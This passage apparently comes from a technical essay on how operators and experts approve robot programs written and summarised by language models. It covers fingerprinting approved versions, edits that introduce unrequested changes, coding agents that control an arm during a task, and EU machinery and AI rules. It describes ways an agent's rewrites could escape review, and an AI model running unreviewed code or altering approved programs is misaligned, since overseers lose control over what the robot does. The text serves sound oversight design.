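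| Feature | Question for the operator | Decision for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| A | Could someone be in the area when the sensor fails? | May the robot ever start without a working sensor? |
| B | Do people enter the area during loading? | Does a safety-rated scanner protect them, or does the program need more checks? |
| C | How often do bottles slip, and who frees them? | After how many attempts should the robot stop? |
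| D | Do hands come near the gripper? | Is the measured force acceptable? |
| E | Does anyone stand beside the path to the tray? | Is 1.0 metre per second acceptable there? |
| F | Is the table ever empty, or does it hold other objects? | What does `find` return in those cases, and what does the arm do next? |

Neither person should be able to approve the other's part. If the operator answers "I don't know", someone should inspect the workplace before the program runs. The expert should test the program as well as read it, because in Siu and colleagues' experiment, people who knew formal logic were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. For the bottle program, the expert should run a test with nobody near the arm, measure the grip force, and disconnect the area sensor to see what the robot does.

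## When the summary and the code disagree

Suppose the operator and the expert both approve the bottle program after reading a faithful summary. Their approval covers the program as it stood that day. A divergence (any mismatch between the approved summary and the program that runs) can still appear a week later, when nobody is checking any more.

### How an approved program changes

| What happens after approval | What the summary still contains | What the robot now does |
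|---|---|---|
| A technician changes `speed=1.0` to `speed=1.5` to catch up on a late order | Highest speed: 1.0 metre per second | Carries bottles at 1.5 metres per second, with more than twice the energy |
| A library update raises the default grip force | 140 newtons | Grips with 200 newtons |
| A colleague moves the tray and records its position again | Move to the stored position "tray" | Carries bottles along a new path, perhaps past someone's seat |
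| The operator adds "give up after three attempts" to the summary, and a model rewrites the program | The old steps and the new limit | Obeys the limit, but may also approach the bottle faster |
| An agent rewrites the gripping steps while the robot is working | The old steps | Follows steps that nobody has read |

The library update is the hardest of these to notice, because neither the thirteen lines nor the summary changes. Comparing them again would reveal the change only if the software also looked up the default again. The person who installs the update may not know about the bottle program, and the same update could affect every other program that uses the gripper.

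After the tray is moved, the sentence "Move to the stored position 'tray'" is still true, but the approval also relied on the operator's answer about where the tray stood and on the expert's view that 1.0 metre per second was acceptable along that path.

### Tying the approval to one version

The remedy is to approve the program together with everything that affects what it does, and to have the robot refuse to run any other combination. This requires a digital fingerprint, which is calculated from a file's contents and is a stronger version of the checksum that protects the safety controller's settings. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one character in a file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

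1. Before approval, software collects the program, the exact version of each library, the stored positions, the robot's settings and the finished summary.
2. It calculates a fingerprint for each item and then one for the whole list.
3. When the reviewers approve, the software stores the overall fingerprint with their names, their answers and the date. It signs this record with a secret key, so that anyone can detect a forged approval. The agent that writes programs must not have access to the key.
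4. Before every start, the robot's control system calculates the fingerprints again from the files that are actually installed. If the overall fingerprint differs from the approved one, the arm stays still.
5. After a deliberate change, the software uses the separate fingerprints to find which item changed. It produces a new summary, shows the reviewers the difference and asks for a new approval.

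After the library update, the operator would see something like this:

Since the reviewer's approval on 2 November, a new version of the gripper library has raised the grip force in step 6 from 140 to 200 newtons.

NOT CHANGED, BUT AFFECTED
The robot keeps trying to grip a bottle, with no limit on attempts.

The rest of the step list is the same.
```

The second heading is there because a change can make an old feature more dangerous. An operator who accepted unlimited attempts at 140 newtons might not accept them at 200. Fixed rules should generate both versions of the summary, since a language model might reword every sentence and make the one real change hard to find.

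The fingerprints will sometimes differ even though the screen has no difference to show. For example, a new library version might recognise bottles differently while its description stays the same. The screen should then report that the library has changed with unknown effects, and an expert should test the program.

The method is also so strict that adding a comment to the code, or recording the tray position a tenth of a millimetre away, would stop the robot and give operators one more request to click through. Software can avoid stopping for comments by calculating the fingerprint from the syntax tree, which leaves them out. For positions, the reviewers could approve a small region and have the robot check that the tray's recorded position lies inside it.

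Small changes can add up. Five increases of 0.1 metres per second would each look minor, but together they would take the carrying speed from 1.0 to 1.5. The screen should therefore compare the new version with the last one whose full summary somebody read.

A matching fingerprint proves that the approved version is running, but not that the summary was true. If the operator had approved the bottle program based on its original one-sentence summary, the fingerprint would match every morning and the robot would still start work with a broken area sensor. The fingerprint also does not cover anything outside the files, such as a new workbench beside the arm or a heavier bottle. After an accident, however, the record would show exactly what the operator had read and which program they had approved.

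### When the reviewer edits the summary

An operator who reads that the robot may keep trying to grip a bottle forever will probably want to change that. The natural way is to edit the sentence, but a system then has to turn the edit into code.

When a user edits a sentence in STEPS, the database system by Tian and colleagues, the system changes only the clause of the query that the sentence describes. Fixed rules handle simple edits, such as a different number or column name, and a small model trained for this job rewrites the clause for anything more complicated. In tests, the model produced exactly the expected clause 90.6% of the time. Its mistakes mostly stay within the step the user has just edited, where the user is most likely to look.

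Editing one step can change other parts of the query, because STEPS has to fit the clauses together into a valid query. If the new clause uses a column from another table, a rule adds that table to the first step, which can drop students who have no entry in it. If the query ends up with two sorting clauses, another rule keeps only the first. These repairs are sensible, but because of them the software should regenerate the step list from the finished query instead of keeping the user's edited version.

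In Cocobo, the service-robot system by Ge and colleagues, GPT-4 regenerates the program when a user asks for a change in the chat, and the system updates the explanation and flowchart to match. One participant understandably complained about not knowing where the changes were, since any part of the program could have changed.

A language model writes code in small pieces and chooses each piece from several likely ones. When it revises a program, it usually reproduces the old lines, but it may change some. If it has only a diagram or summary instead of the old code, it also has to guess any missing details, such as a speed. Even a low error rate matters in a long program. If each line has a 0.1% chance of an unrequested change, the chance of at least one is about 1.3% for 13 lines and 26% for 300.

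Changing one clause has its own danger, however. Suppose a system adds the limit of three attempts to the bottle program by replacing only the gripping loop:

```python
            for attempt in range(3):
                if grip(part):
                    break
                move_above(part, 0.10, speed=0.25)
            move_to("tray", speed=1.0)
```

The first line allows three attempts, and `break` ends them early if the grip succeeds. After a third failure, the program goes on to the last line. The arm carries an empty gripper to the tray at full speed and opens it. The tray is still not full, so the arm comes back for three more attempts, perhaps at the same bottle. The requested change has moved the endless repetition from the inner loop to the outer one, although every other line is exactly as the operator approved it.

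A model that rewrote the whole program would be more likely to add a step for the third failure. It is probably safest to let the model propose changes anywhere and then have ordinary software compare the old and new syntax trees. The software would show the reviewer every difference and mark those outside the edited step as unrequested. Cocobo partly implements this idea with MagicDebug, a function that lets users select boxes and change only those, but only four of the 16 participants used it.

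### Programs written during the task

Some systems never write a finished program that anyone could approve. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a general-purpose coding agent in control of a robot arm for the whole task. The agent looks at camera images, writes and runs short programs, checks the result and writes more. In one assembly run, a tube fell over as the gripper let go. The agent picked the tube up at a 15-degree tilt, lowered it upright and checked that it stood before continuing.

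An operator could in theory approve each short program before it ran, but every approval would have lengthened a run that already took 48.6 minutes. The operator would also lose attention under a stream of requests. Approval therefore has to cover what the agent may do and leave the method to the agent.

Jia and colleagues' system has a natural place for such limits. The agent can use seven commands. Four of them return information or images, and the other three move the gripper to a position, move the joints, or open and close the gripper. A separate controller turns these commands into motion and keeps the arm within a set workspace and set motion limits. For the bottle job, an operator might approve a text like this invented one:

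> The robot chooses how to load the bottles and may do it differently each time. It stays inside the marked area and never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second. It grips with at most 60 newtons. It stops if the scanner detects a person or stops working. It may pick up only bottles.

A safety controller with the right equipment could enforce everything except the last sentence, because whether an object is a bottle depends on the agent's own interpretation of the camera image.

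The main argument for this approach is that it works on tasks where fixed programs fail. On three real tasks, the agent succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. Frozen programs refined by another system, ASPIRE, succeeded in three of 25, and graphs from Graph-as-Policy succeeded in none. Jia and colleagues adapted both of the other systems to their robot, which may have put those systems at a disadvantage, and the frozen programs in *ACE-CaP-0* did far better on other tasks. The agent's advantage is probably largest where parts slip, fall or need precise fitting.

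Limits are also shorter than most summaries, and they hold in situations nobody foresaw because the agent's code cannot override the safety controller.

However, the reviewer learns only what the robot cannot do. The limits have to be safe everywhere in the workspace, so they will often slow a good program unnecessarily. If the tray is 1.5 metres away, carrying a bottle there takes 6 seconds at 0.25 metres per second but 1.5 seconds at the original speed. An expert might allow the original speed along a path where nobody stands.

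An arm that never leaves its marked area can still throw a bottle out of it. In another task, Jia and colleagues' agent swung the arm in a circle and released an object so that it flew into a target area, succeeding in nine of ten attempts. The approval therefore also needs a list of forbidden combinations, such as opening the gripper while the arm is moving quickly.

The agent can also save notes and programs for later runs. In one experiment, the robot took 17.8% less time on average to build a pyramid of blocks with the fifth version of these notes than with the empty first version. It worked differently even though the model was the same. A fingerprint would therefore have to cover the model, the commands, the limits and the notes, and the agent would need a new approval whenever it added to the notes. A simpler rule is to delete the notes before each run and accept slower work.

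### What the reviewer approved

If the robot injures someone through a feature that the summary left out, people will disagree about what the operator agreed to. Some will say the operator approved the summary, because that is all they could read, and others will say they approved the program, because that is what the robot ran. Which view prevails matters to the operator, the company that makes the software, and the integrator (the company that assembles the arm, gripper and safety devices into an installation).

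| | If the operator approved the summary | If the operator approved the program |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Answers for anything the summary omits or gets wrong | Can point to the approval, and has less reason to improve the summary |
| Integrator | Has to protect people from behaviour that the summary does not mention | Can treat every feature of the program as accepted |
| Operator | Answers only for what the screen showed | Answers for a 140-newton default they had no way to find |

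Neither approving the summary nor approving the program is enough on its own. Thousands of different programs fit the summary "The robot puts bottles in the tray", so approving it does not settle which program may run. Approving a specific program settles this, but reviewers who cannot read code then take the blame for faults they are the least able to spot.

It seems better to separate permission from responsibility. The permission should cover only the exact program that the fingerprint identifies. The operator should be responsible only for what the screen showed and what they answered. If the summary contained only "checks that the area is clear", the operator is not to blame for feature A, and the maker has to explain the omission. If the screen showed that the robot starts even with a failed sensor, and the operator answered that nobody ever enters the area although people cross it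 on every shift, the operator shares the blame. An employer who gave them no time to read may also share it.

The person who installed the library update without a new approval should be responsible for the extra 60 newtons, along with the integrator if the robot had no check to stop it. This is a proposal for dividing responsibility fairly, and a court might divide it differently.

### What EU law requires

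*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires the manufacturer to assess the machine's risks, declare that the machine meets the safety requirements and take responsibility for its compliance. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as the manufacturer. An operator's approval of a program does not appear to shift any of this responsibility.

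Anyone who later makes a "substantial modification" to machinery takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects, unless they are a private person changing their own machine for their own use. The change can be digital. It counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also make the machine need either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

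Loading the bottle program onto a robot sold to run customers' own programs would probably not meet these conditions, because the manufacturer planned for new programs. It could meet them if the manufacturer had planned only for slow, light work and the factory had to add a scanner and alter the safety controller to make the bottle program acceptable.

The law can also forbid a program that everyone has approved. It requires that if any part of a protective device fails, the machine must be unable to start or its moving parts must stop. If the area sensor counts as a protective device, feature A breaks this rule, even if the screen described the feature clearly.

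The rules on instructions cover the machine, not each program it runs. Instructions must be clear, be in a language that users easily understand, and cover the remaining risks. If blockages are likely, the instructions must explain how to clear them safely, which matters when a gripper is stuck on a bottle. The wording for non-professional operators must suit the level of education one can reasonably expect them to have. But the manufacturer supplies the instructions with the machine, so they cannot describe a program that a language model writes two years later.

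The Regulation has no rule on summaries of programs. The closest requirement covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must design such a machine to inform operators, in terms they can follow, of its next actions and the reasons for them. This would suit an agent that writes code during the task, but it probably does not cover the bottle program, which is frozen and so does not evolve. Self-evolving machines must also stay within a defined task and movement space, which resembles approval by limits. The Regulation defines source code as "understandable to humans", which is hardly true for a lay reviewer.

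The European Union's rules require part of what a fingerprint would provide. A machine must be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. The library update should therefore leave a trace, and the new tray position may too. But the rules do not require the robot to stop running after such a change, or anyone to update the summary.

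In January 2026, industry groups used CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) to ask for a delay to those provisions, which include these rules. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force on 27 July and does not include that delay. *Webinar*, an event page from the Swedish research institute RISE, still lists 20 January 2027 as the start date for the Machinery Regulation.

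The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. These include Article 14 on human oversight, which, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and stop them. The article does not mention plain-language summaries.

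| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching new requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) therefore calls that regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

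The oversight duty may not apply to the tools that write and describe robot programs. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or helping the user do not qualify, which would exclude most programming assistants. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a model that writes `clear = True`.

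Whether a summary tool has a safety function could depend on how its maker describes it. It arguably has one if the maker sells it as a way for operators to catch dangerous programs, but not if the maker sells it as a convenience. This gives makers a reason to promise less about their summaries, even if operators rely on them just as much.
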